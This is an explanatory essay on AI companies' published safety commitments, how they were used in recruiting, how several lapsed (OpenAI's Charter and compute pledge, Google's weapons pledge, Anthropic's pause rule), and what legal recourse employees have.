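# Safety commitments as recruitment promises, and what employees can do when they lapse

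## What AI companies promised and how the promises reach employees

A safety commitment is a published statement by an AI company that it will or will not do something to limit the risks of its AI. Since about 2018, companies have put such statements into charters, blog posts, lists of principles and long risk policies. The best known come from Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models and was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees). The companies wrote them mainly for the public and governments, but job candidates read them too, and some employees say they chose their employer because of them. Several have since lapsed, meaning that the company dropped them, weakened them or did not carry them out, whether or not it said so.

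Suppose a machine-learning researcher joins a company and turns down another offer, partly because of the company's published safety policy. Two years later, the company removes the part of the policy that mattered to her. She wants to know whether she can sue, whether she can criticise the company in public and keep her job, and whether resigning or organising with colleagues would change anything. Much depends on exactly what the company committed to, because commitments differ a good deal.

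### Five kinds of commitment

Pledges of resources are the easiest promises to check. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to devote to that work, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Although the pledge includes an amount and a period, its wording leaves unclear whether the team could expect a steady share each year or the whole amount by the end.

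A second kind of promise is a pledge to pause if some condition arises. Anthropic (2023) made one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its policy for managing catastrophic risks. The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter precautions at each level. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay release if its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to take the precautions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an account by the outside research centre GovAI, describes the original text in the same way. The pledge required nothing until a model came near a threshold, and Anthropic itself ran the tests that would show whether one had.

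Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay development in certain cases, for instance when it has clear evidence of a lead over every competitor, but no longer commits it to meet its full safety recommendations alone. The company also reserves the freedom to pause whenever it sees fit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models. So a company can pause without a standing promise to do so, but the difference for employees is that it can also end such a pause whenever it chooses.

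Some commitments concern who controls the company and for whose benefit. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. From 2019, a legal structure backed these commitments. A nonprofit board controlled the for-profit business, and a cap limited what investors could earn. In *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees argued that the two attorneys general had the power to enforce the nonprofit's purpose.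 Working at OpenAI does not in itself give employees that power.

A company can also rule out certain uses of its technology. In June 2018, Google listed weapons among the applications it would not pursue, but it removed the list in February 2025. This kind of commitment can directly affect an engineer's work, since she may be assigned to a project she thought the company had ruled out.

The last kind covers how staff may raise concerns. In the RSP, Anthropic promises a process for reporting non-compliance anonymously and protection for those who use it. It also promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements (contract terms that bar a person from criticising a company) in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Unlike a pledge to humanity at large, these promises are meant to benefit employees specifically, and an employee has a much simpler argument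 that the company made them to her. But they are only useful to people who know what is happening. Since July 2026, Anthropic has guaranteed the unredacted version of its Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. The rest receive a minimally redacted version.

### The main lapses

Some lapses are public because the company disclosed them. Anthropic's changelog for 14 May 2025, for example, records that the company narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders. In October 2024, Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of safety tests three days later than its own rules allowed and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques. It judged the risk from these failures minimal. Other lapses become public only because people talk to reporters. Fortune (2024)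 reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, that the team never received the computing power it was promised.

| Commitment | Made | Lapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and assist it | April 2018 | 26 April 2026 (absent from new principles) |
| Google: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | 4 February 2025 |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' returns | 11 March 2019 | 28 October 2025 |
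| OpenAI: 20% of secured computing power for Superalignment | 5 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 (date of press report) |
| Anthropic: define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | 19 September 2023 | 31 March 2025 |
| Anthropic: pause if precautions fall behind, whatever competitors do | 19 September 2023 | 24 February 2026 |

The first row is the most doubtful. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out how OpenAI now means to operate, and Euronews (2026) noted that it does not mention stepping aside for another project. But the 2018 Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so the company has not clearly withdrawn the promise. Some other changes probably do not belong in the table. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares successive versions and finds that the 2024 one no longer mentions safety. The omission may reflect the company's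 priorities, but a mission statement commits a company to very little.

### The legal vocabulary

Nearly all the American jobs in question are at-will, the US default, which means either side can end the job at any time for any lawful reason. California has written this rule into section 2922 of its Labor Code. It is unlawful, for example, to dismiss a researcher because of her race or because she reported a crime to the authorities. But a change of company policy does not by itself give her a claim, and she cannot normally argue that the company owed her the job for any particular length of time.

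An employee who sues over a broken commitment will usually have to show reliance, meaning that she acted on what the company told her, for example by leaving another job. The commitment need not have been her only reason, but it must have been a real one, and the company's lawyers will ask how much the salary and shares influenced her. Her reliance must also have been reasonable, which is difficult to show if the document containing the commitment warned that it would change.

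If an employee wins a lawsuit over a lapsed safety commitment, the usual remedy is money to compensate her for what she lost by taking the job. She might much prefer an order restoring the old policy, but courts seldom give an individual employee that kind of control over a business, so she could win without changing the policy.

Lawyers also separate three sorts of statement that look alike on a web page. A promise binds the speaker to future conduct, as when Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would "commit to pause". A statement of fact is true or false when someone makes it, as when OpenAI announced in 2019 that its investors and employees all signed agreements putting the Charter first. A statement of intention reports a present plan. OpenAI wrote in the Superalignment announcement that it planned to share the results of the work broadly, and Anthropic (2026) describes the targets in its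 new safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

People can change their plans without having lied, but announcing a plan one does not have misstates a fact about one's own state of mind. California's Civil Code treats a promise made with no intention of performing it as a form of deceit. Statements are not always easy to classify. "We are dedicating 20%" is phrased as a report of something already under way, though most of the four years lay in the future. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" could be a fact about the nonprofit's directors, a promise, or what lawyers call puffery, which is praise or aspiration too vague for anyone to rely on.

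### How a commitment reaches a recruit

How a promise reaches an employee affects who made it, to whom, whether she can prove it, and whether it came before or after she took the job.

Most candidates first read a company's commitments on its website. Commitments made this way are legally weak because the company is addressing the general public, nobody signs anything, and the text often includes a warning that it will change. Anthropic's first RSP, for example, said the company would update the document periodically. But it is easy to prove what the company published. Anthropic publicly lists each version of the policy with the date it took effect, so a researcher who accepted an offer in January 2025 can show that version 2.0 was in force.

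A job advert is aimed at a much smaller group, the people the company wants to hire. The clearest example is OpenAI's Superalignment announcement, which put the 20% pledge and the search for "excellent ML researchers and engineers" in the same opening paragraph and ended with a link to the open positions. A researcher who applied through that page has a better argument that the company meant her to act on the pledge than someone who found a policy document on her own.

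In an interview, a candidate may ask a hiring manager whether the company would really delay a launch, and get a direct answer. That answer may be the most specific assurance she receives, but there is often no record of it, and the company can argue that the manager had no authority to bind it. The offer letter typically covers pay, title and at-will status. It often includes an integration clause, which states that the letter is the whole agreement and replaces anything said earlier. Such a clause can prevent her from relying on the company's website or the interview in a contract claim, but it is much less help to the employer against a fraud claim. A candidate who cares about a particular commitment has good reason to ask for it in the letter, though few companies are likely to agree.

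Employees also hear assurances after they join. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Decoder reported that they described the Charter as central to their decision to join. According to Firstpost, they also said OpenAI regularly used its nonprofit structure to recruit. They recalled an all-hands meeting in late 2020 at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the nonprofit's oversight "critical". Employees who heard this may have stayed because of it, or turned down rival offers. The judge refused to accept the brief because it offered factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before her, so she never weighed whether it was accurate. OpenAI responded to the former employees that its nonprofit was not going anywhere and that its mission would stay the same, Fortune (2025) reported.

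Of the ways a safety commitment reaches employees, only equity documents have them sign a text about the commitment itself. *Not for Private Gain* quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement that investors and employees agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even at the cost of some or all of their financial stake. This agreement mostly binds the employee, who accepts that the Charter may cost her money. Whether it also gives her any right to enforce the Charter is a separate question. Still, a company that had its recruits sign a document about the Charter's priority will find it awkward to argue later that nobody should have taken the Charter seriously.

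### Which law covers the job

California law governs most of these jobs because most of the work happens in the state. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google in Mountain View. Employers cannot easily avoid California law by contract. Section 925 of the Labor Code lets an employee who mainly lives and works in California void a term required as a condition of the job if it would move her disputes to another state or remove California's protection. The exception is a term that her own lawyer negotiated. Share plans are a partial exception in practice, because the companies incorporate in Delaware and often choose Delaware law for matters of stock.

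New York has the same at-will default, and its courts are generally less receptive to employees who sue over informal assurances. Federal law applies in every state and matters most when employees act together. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has no at-will rule. After a qualifying period, which falls from two years to six months on 1 January 2027, a British employer needs a fair reason to dismiss someone. In the European Union, national law governs contracts, but EU rules on AI and on whistleblowers (workers who report wrongdoing or danger) also apply. In both the UK and the EU, a contract clause choosing foreign law cannot remove the basic protections of the country where the employee usually works.

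### Two views of the same documents

People who agree on all these facts still disagree about what the commitments were. Some see them as promises that companies used to attract people who had other options and who gave something up in return. Others see them as policies, which the companies openly described as subject to change and which any sensible reader would have expected to change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange that illustrates both views. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewritten RSP among Anthropic's failings because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

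Part of the disagreement is about whether words like "commit to pause" were exact enough for a court to tell when the company had broken its pledge. Another part is about whether the company meant the pledge when it made it. If it did in 2023 and changed its mind in 2026, the employee has a grievance but probably not a fraud claim, so it matters what the executives intended at the time, which outsiders rarely know. California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a risk framework and follow it since January 2026, but this may not help the employee. Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in documents separate from the RSP, so the policy that persuaded her to join may not be the one the state can enforce.

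The two camps disagree more about how much leverage employees have than about protecting employees who speak up. Someone can think a company was free to change its policy and still think employees should be able to report the change, or a hidden failure to follow the policy, without losing their jobs. On leverage, those who see the commitments as promises tend to think a company that recruits on safety has to worry about losing the people it recruited that way. Sceptics reply that a company under competitive pressure can replace them, and that the people who leave are the ones who would have objected next time.

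## The view that safety commitments were promises

People who see the commitments as promises think it matters little that the company put them on its website instead of in offer letters, because it knew job candidates were reading them and wanted candidates to act on what they read. By the time the company dropped a commitment, the people it hired had already worked there for years.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI, where former staff have put their names to the claim.

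### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief, a document in which people outside a case offer the court information or arguments, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing to stop its restructuring. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the twelve, who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Most of them had worked in AI safety, alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

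They objected to the nonprofit losing control of OpenAI's for-profit arm. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced that the arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company that balances profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would keep shares in it but no longer run it. According to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*, Lessig wrote that this would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments.

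The former employees cared about control because they thought the Charter depended on it. The Charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI and help it instead. Keeping that promise could wipe out much of the value of investors' stakes. A nonprofit board with a duty to humanity could still order it, but a company that answers to shareholders would have strong reason not to. The former employees argued that after the restructuring OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to the clause, and that its shareholders would push it to race ahead, possibly cutting corners on safety.

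This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because the former employees say they relied on who had the power to overrule the investors. That is more solid than a phrase like "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which a sceptic can say no sensible person relies on. Recruits could check who held that power before signing, and OpenAI's leaders drew attention to it. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

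The Decoder reported former employees' claim that OpenAI made its nonprofit governance a key selling point in recruiting, above all to candidates who worried about AI safety. Some of those candidates reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit's oversight would keep OpenAI honest. The choice of OpenAI over Anthropic is stronger evidence that nonprofit control mattered, because Anthropic was also safety-minded but had no nonprofit in charge, while candidates could have had many reasons to prefer a smaller company to Google. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic differed in other ways, and people are not always reliable about why they took a job years earlier. Altman's remark about oversight at the late-2020 staff meeting bears only on why people stayed.

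The former employees can only speak to why they joined, but there is also some evidence of what OpenAI hoped to gain. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, looked at the emails made public through Musk's lawsuit. She told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon Its Nonprofit*, that the founders' reasoning "really was driven by recruiting needs". If she reads the emails correctly, the founders chose nonprofit status partly to persuade people to join, which makes it hard to treat the employees' reliance as an accident.

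### Markov's declaration

The brief is compatible with OpenAI having meant the Charter at the time and changed course later. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in his own declaration. He wrote that the Charter "had been used as a smokescreen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and that it had provided no real check on the company's growth or its pursuit of AGI. He said the restructuring plan had further convinced him that the Charter and mission were all along "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public".

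Markov reached this conclusion through a different dispute, over OpenAI's requirement that departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. Altman at first denied knowing about this, but documents with his signature later surfaced. Markov concluded that Altman had lied to employees about the agreements, and was therefore probably lying to them about other important things, including how sincerely the company held to its Charter.

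The last step is weak. An executive can lie about an embarrassing exit agreement and still have believed in a charter that the company published in 2018. The restructuring does not settle the question either, because a company would want to restructure if it had never meant the Charter, or if it had meant it and then found that investors would not put up tens of billions of dollars under a nonprofit's control. Markov's declaration is good evidence that he felt deceived and of when he began to feel that way, but it is much weaker evidence of what Altman intended when Markov was hired, and a fraud claim would need proof of that intent.

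His claim that the Charter provided no real check needs some qualification. The nonprofit's board did use its power in November 2023, when it fired Altman. He was back within days, with help from Microsoft and after a revolt by OpenAI's employees, whose chance to sell billions of dollars of equity was at stake. The check existed, but it failed the first time anyone tested it. The episode is also awkward for the promise view, because staff who had presumably heard the same talk about nonprofit oversight sided with Altman against the board. The twelve probably speak for a minority of the workforce, mostly people in safety jobs, who worked there in large part because of the Charter.

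Dismissing Markov as a partisan would be unfair. He now works for Anthropic, a direct competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also said publicly that the filing had nothing to do with supporting Musk. Jan Leike, who was not one of the twelve and had co-led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, objected to the restructuring in similar terms, writing that it was "not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI".

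### OpenAI's answer and the judge's refusal

OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. It gave its assurance about the nonprofit and the mission, and said that the for-profit arm was taking the same legal form as xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

The jab about Anthropic is partly fair, since people who work for a public benefit corporation can hardly object to that structure in itself. But their complaint was that OpenAI had recruited them with something stronger and was now taking it away. The assurance that the nonprofit would stay didn't answer this complaint either, because a nonprofit can remain a wealthy shareholder without controlling the company. Markov made the same objection when OpenAI set up a commission to advise on the nonprofit's future, saying the question was whether the nonprofit would keep legal control. In May 2025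 OpenAI changed its plan and said the nonprofit would keep control.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's refusal of the brief that same month had much to do with the stage of the case. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, when a court assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so more facts would not have helped. In an online discussion of the ruling, *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, one commenter said that outsiders to a case normally have to offer a legal perspective that the parties lack, whereas the twelve had mainly described meetings, memos and who had promised what. Evidence of that sort has to come from witnesses. Others in the discussion wondered why the judge had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an AI policy group. The most likely explanation is that Encode filed when she was deciding whether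 to halt the restructuring temporarily, a decision in which the public interest is a factor.

More basically, Musk's case depended on what OpenAI had promised him, so what employees had heard and believed was at most background. None of the twelve was asking for anything on their own behalf.

One of them, Rosie Campbell (listed in the brief as Rosemary Campbell), eventually testified when Musk's lawyers called her at the trial in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her, and that during her years there the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products. She left after learning at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI. On cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products take a great deal of computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily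 require it. Her testimony supports the modest version of the promise view, in which the mission was a real reason for joining, but it does not show that she would have gone elsewhere without it. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the jury was deciding Musk's claims, not hers.

### The pause commitment at Anthropic

At Anthropic the argument is about the pledge to pause, which the company gave up in February 2026. Here the best-known account comes from an outsider. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote that month that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to the mast. (The image comes from Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.)

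Habryka had been pressing these employees about a different issue, his belief that Anthropic had promised not to advance the state of AI capabilities and had broken that promise. Many of them disputed this. By his account, they contrasted any vague assurance of that kind with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to.

That context makes his account stronger evidence for the promise view. The employees cited the RSP to reassure someone who doubted that Anthropic kept its word, and it could reassure him only if the company was not free to drop it when it became inconvenient. Habryka says none of them told him the policy depended on competitors adopting something similar. At most, they said Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what an effective one looked like.

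Another participant in the same debate similarly argued that people expected Anthropic to adjust its precautions, but not to remove the rule that tied dangerous capabilities to a pause. This person said many had relied on that rule and made career decisions because of it. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version of the policy at Anthropic, replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

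Karnofsky has a point about the evidence. Habryka, a critic of the company, was reporting conversations from memory and without names. The employees in his story were giving the assurance and had already taken the job, so the story shows how they understood the policy, not whether it had recruited them. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that they said similar things to friends who were thinking of applying. The Anthropic case seems to have nothing yet like the named and partly sworn accounts from OpenAI.

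Habryka's second argument, which does not depend on anyone's memory, is that a pledge to pause means nothing unless it restricts later revisions. If a company's leaders can rewrite the condition for pausing whenever they would prefer to carry on, their judgement at the time decides whether the company pauses, just as it would without a policy. He says a company that wanted to keep full discretion should have presented the RSP as an internal document shared for transparency, with no promise about the future. However, the 2023 text did say Anthropic would update the policy, so the two sides disagree about whether a right to update it includes a right to abandon its central rule.

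Habryka also thinks the reliance went well beyond Anthropic's staff. He estimated that about 60% of the people and money in AI safety had moved into plans built around such commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and persuading companies to say in advance how they would respond. Someone from METR, a nonprofit that does this kind of testing, disputed part of this picture, saying that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Both figures are rough. If Habryka is even half right, many of those who changed their plans because of the RSP never worked for Anthropic, and they would find it harder than its employees to argue that the company had promised them anything.

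### Do such commitments attract people?

This view assumes that a company's good intentions affect who applies and on what terms. Economists have tested that assumption, though with employers very unlike OpenAI. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano ran two field experiments on online marketplaces for short jobs. She told randomly chosen workers about the employer's social responsibility, and they were willing to work for less than workers who weren't told.

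In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List created a firm and hired real workers. They varied the wage on offer and whether they advertised the work as socially oriented. The social message brought in 25% more applicants, about the same effect as a 36% rise in pay. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work. The study drew on only a little over 110 job seekers, split between the different offers, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact percentages.

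It is unclear how much of this applies to AI researchers. Someone who accepts slightly less for an afternoon's work gives up very little, and there is no reason to expect a researcher to give up the same percentage of a very large pay package. On the other hand, a researcher with several generous offers can choose between them on grounds other than pay. A safety commitment may also matter more to a researcher than an employer's charitable work would, because it can determine what the job involves. For example, the commitment of 20% of OpenAI's computing power affected what research the Superalignment team could expect to do.

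The accounts from OpenAI cannot fill this gap, because they come from people who left and were unhappy enough to say so. Colleagues who joined for the salary or the research had no reason to file a brief. The experiments measured the effect of giving workers a message, but an employee facing a lapse wants to know what happens when the employer withdraws it.

Burbano's result suggests one measure of what such an employee has lost, the extra pay she could have earned elsewhere. At OpenAI that figure could easily be negative. Investors valued the company at $300 billion by the spring of 2025, so a researcher who turned down Google for OpenAI's mission and received equity may have ended up far richer as a result. The former employees regret having spent years building a company they say they would not have chosen, and a comparison of pay does not measure that.

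## The view that safety commitments were always revisable

People who defend the companies first point out that the commitments came with warnings that they could be revised. Anthropic's RSP is the best test of this view because the person who led the 2026 rewrite defended it at length in public.

### The pause commitment before 2026

Anthropic's pledge to pause had a narrow exception from the beginning. According to GovAI, the 2023 text mentioned only an "extreme emergency" in which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions. The example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI would help to stop it.

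Version 2.0, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic said it might lower its precautions if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. If it did so, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

So the date someone joined matters. A researcher who accepted an offer in early 2024 could have read a pledge with an exception for something close to a rogue developer. By 2025 the exception covered an ordinary careless competitor, and a recruit who had read it could hardly be surprised that competitors affected the pledge. Many recruits probably read neither version closely, since GovAI says the exception was in a footnote.

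Other revisions mostly gave Anthropic more latitude. Version 2.0 doubled the longest interval between rounds of safety testing from three months to six, because Anthropic said the shorter interval led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far from the danger thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. The company said in its changelog that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into levels, and that it makes more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades its precautions.

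Anyone who followed the changelog had therefore seen Anthropic change the tests, the thresholds and the security standard within two years, with an explanation each time. This only partly supports the view that the commitments were always revisable, because Anthropic also said in the October 2024 entry that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Until 2026, a careful reader would have seen changes to the details but not to this central rule.

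### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the central rule. Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do, so if one stops to improve its precautions and the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore rewrote the rule before its exception applied, rather than invoking the exception.

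Anthropic dropped several other commitments along with the pause. It no longer lists the controls it will need at future safety levels. It had implied that it would eventually protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by hostile states, a standard close to what the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4. It now recommends this to the whole industry instead. GovAI also points out that Anthropic no longer promises to write an "affirmative case", an argument that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels, once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher.

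Anthropic kept the precautions it already had, including filters that stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, the channel for staff reports and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

Three new measures replace the pause. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its view of the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explaining why it is carrying on. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out nonbinding goals for security and safety research. If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

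An appendix describes two cases in which Anthropic would still have to delay. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that can replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
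- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

These cases leave out a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Under the current text, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in such a race, but it no longer has to. An employee who joined because the company would have to stop in that situation has lost that commitment.

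### Karnofsky's case for revising

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and explained it in a long post on the day it came out, speaking for himself. He worked with METR, the testing nonprofit, to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, so he knows what their designers intended. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and critics raised his financial interest in the company. That interest is a reason to check his claims, but most of his argument does not depend on trusting him.

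He says one aim of the policies was to make companies work urgently on precautions, because falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing. The designers also wanted to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about which dangers to look for. None of these aims requires an ironclad promise. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that people who assumed it was had criticised the project as unrealistic.

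Karnofsky also says the designers planned for exceptions. To address the objection that cautious companies would slow down while others rushed ahead, METR's original proposal allowed developers to write flexibility into their policies. A company using that flexibility was supposed to say so openly to its employees, its board and the authorities, and to admit that its scaling was no longer safe.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. As people understood the old policy, Anthropic would then have to protect its models against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. This gave staff a strong motive to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold, so the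 policy could make the company less honest about the dangers it was meant to address.

The evidence was also less clear than the designers had expected. Anthropic adopted its stricter precautions in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded that companies would cross no single threshold early enough to prevent harm and late enough to convince anyone else.

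He credits the old policy with getting many teams with other priorities to cooperate on making the models resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. He doubts this would have happened otherwise. He concludes that a published target works when it is ambitious but achievable, which is the thinking behind the Roadmap.

Karnofsky also thought that a company that paused alone to raise the alarm would look deluded in the political climate of early 2026, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He added that a company in the lead is better placed to call for a general slowdown than one that has fallen behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.

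I find the argument about incentives the most persuasive of these because it gives a reason to change the policy even if every rival were equally careful. The argument about escape clauses is weaker than it looks.

### The replies

Critics replied with Habryka's point that a commitment the company can change at will is not a commitment. Karnofsky partly answers this when he says that embarrassment was supposed to deter the company from abandoning its commitments. A company that has to abandon a rule publicly does face embarrassment that a company without one avoids. But the embarrassment only helps if it is strong enough to change the decision, and in February it was not.

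The other main reply is that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it wanted one. Karnofsky had published sample wording that let a company stop following its policy if a developer that ignored such rules came close to building more capable models. Anthropic did write an exception in 2023, but chose to limit it to an extreme emergency. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone understood the pledge to depend on what competitors did. The reply is much weaker for the October 2024 version, which was conditional in roughly the way Karnofsky recommended.

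METR's version of flexibility also came with a duty to warn of danger. In February, Anthropic adopted the flexibility without that duty, on the grounds that its current models did not pose a high risk. It has since had to take on part of the duty, and must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as risky.

Some critics disputed the premise that a lone pause leaves careless developers in front. They said a developer is cautious because of what it does, so one that moves as fast as its reckless rivals is no longer cautious. This seems right about the meaning of "cautious" but less decisive about whether a company should pause. A company could have better safeguards than its rivals at the same speed, and whether that is better than stopping depends on how dangerous the models are.

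Karnofsky wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitment. He also conceded that there was probably some truth in the claim that people had made career decisions because of it, though the claim lacked specifics. But he said he would never have agreed in 2023 to a policy that could change only in its details.

### Why it matters who promised what to whom

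Karnofsky cited the lack of specifics to defend his company's good faith, but a court would notice that lack too. A widespread impression that Anthropic would pause does not prove that any one employee relied on a particular assurance.

Anthropic's chief executive has now provided better evidence about recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He says he asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He calls the effect on other companies very strong, and it is part of what he means by a "race to the top" on safety.

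This makes it hard for Anthropic to argue that it never expected candidates to act on its safety practices. But it does not show which practice attracted any particular employee, or that anyone told her the practice would last. She might have joined for the company's published research on how models work internally, which the rewrite did not change.

California law also gives some support to the idea that policies can change. Employers there can often end an open-ended workplace policy after reasonable notice, and the state's AI statute, SB 53, lets a developer modify its published framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Neither rule excuses a company that misled a recruit about its intentions.

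### Judgments in between

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the new policy for GovAI, were at first rather negative about it, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after looking at the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

They compared three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which the company believed would have meant losing its place at the frontier. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third option.

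GovAI also thought that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding and failed to correct them. Its authors were less troubled than others by the loss of the pledge, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. That is reasonable for specialists in AI policy, but it is not much comfort to an employee who believed the company. It also suggests that the people best able to read these documents already gave them little weight.

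They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would weaken their own and offer nothing in return, and that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress.

The early record on that last point is mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met a goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters. To meet the goal, the system had to find more than the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses. But Anthropic set the goal and, in its own report, judged whether it had been met.

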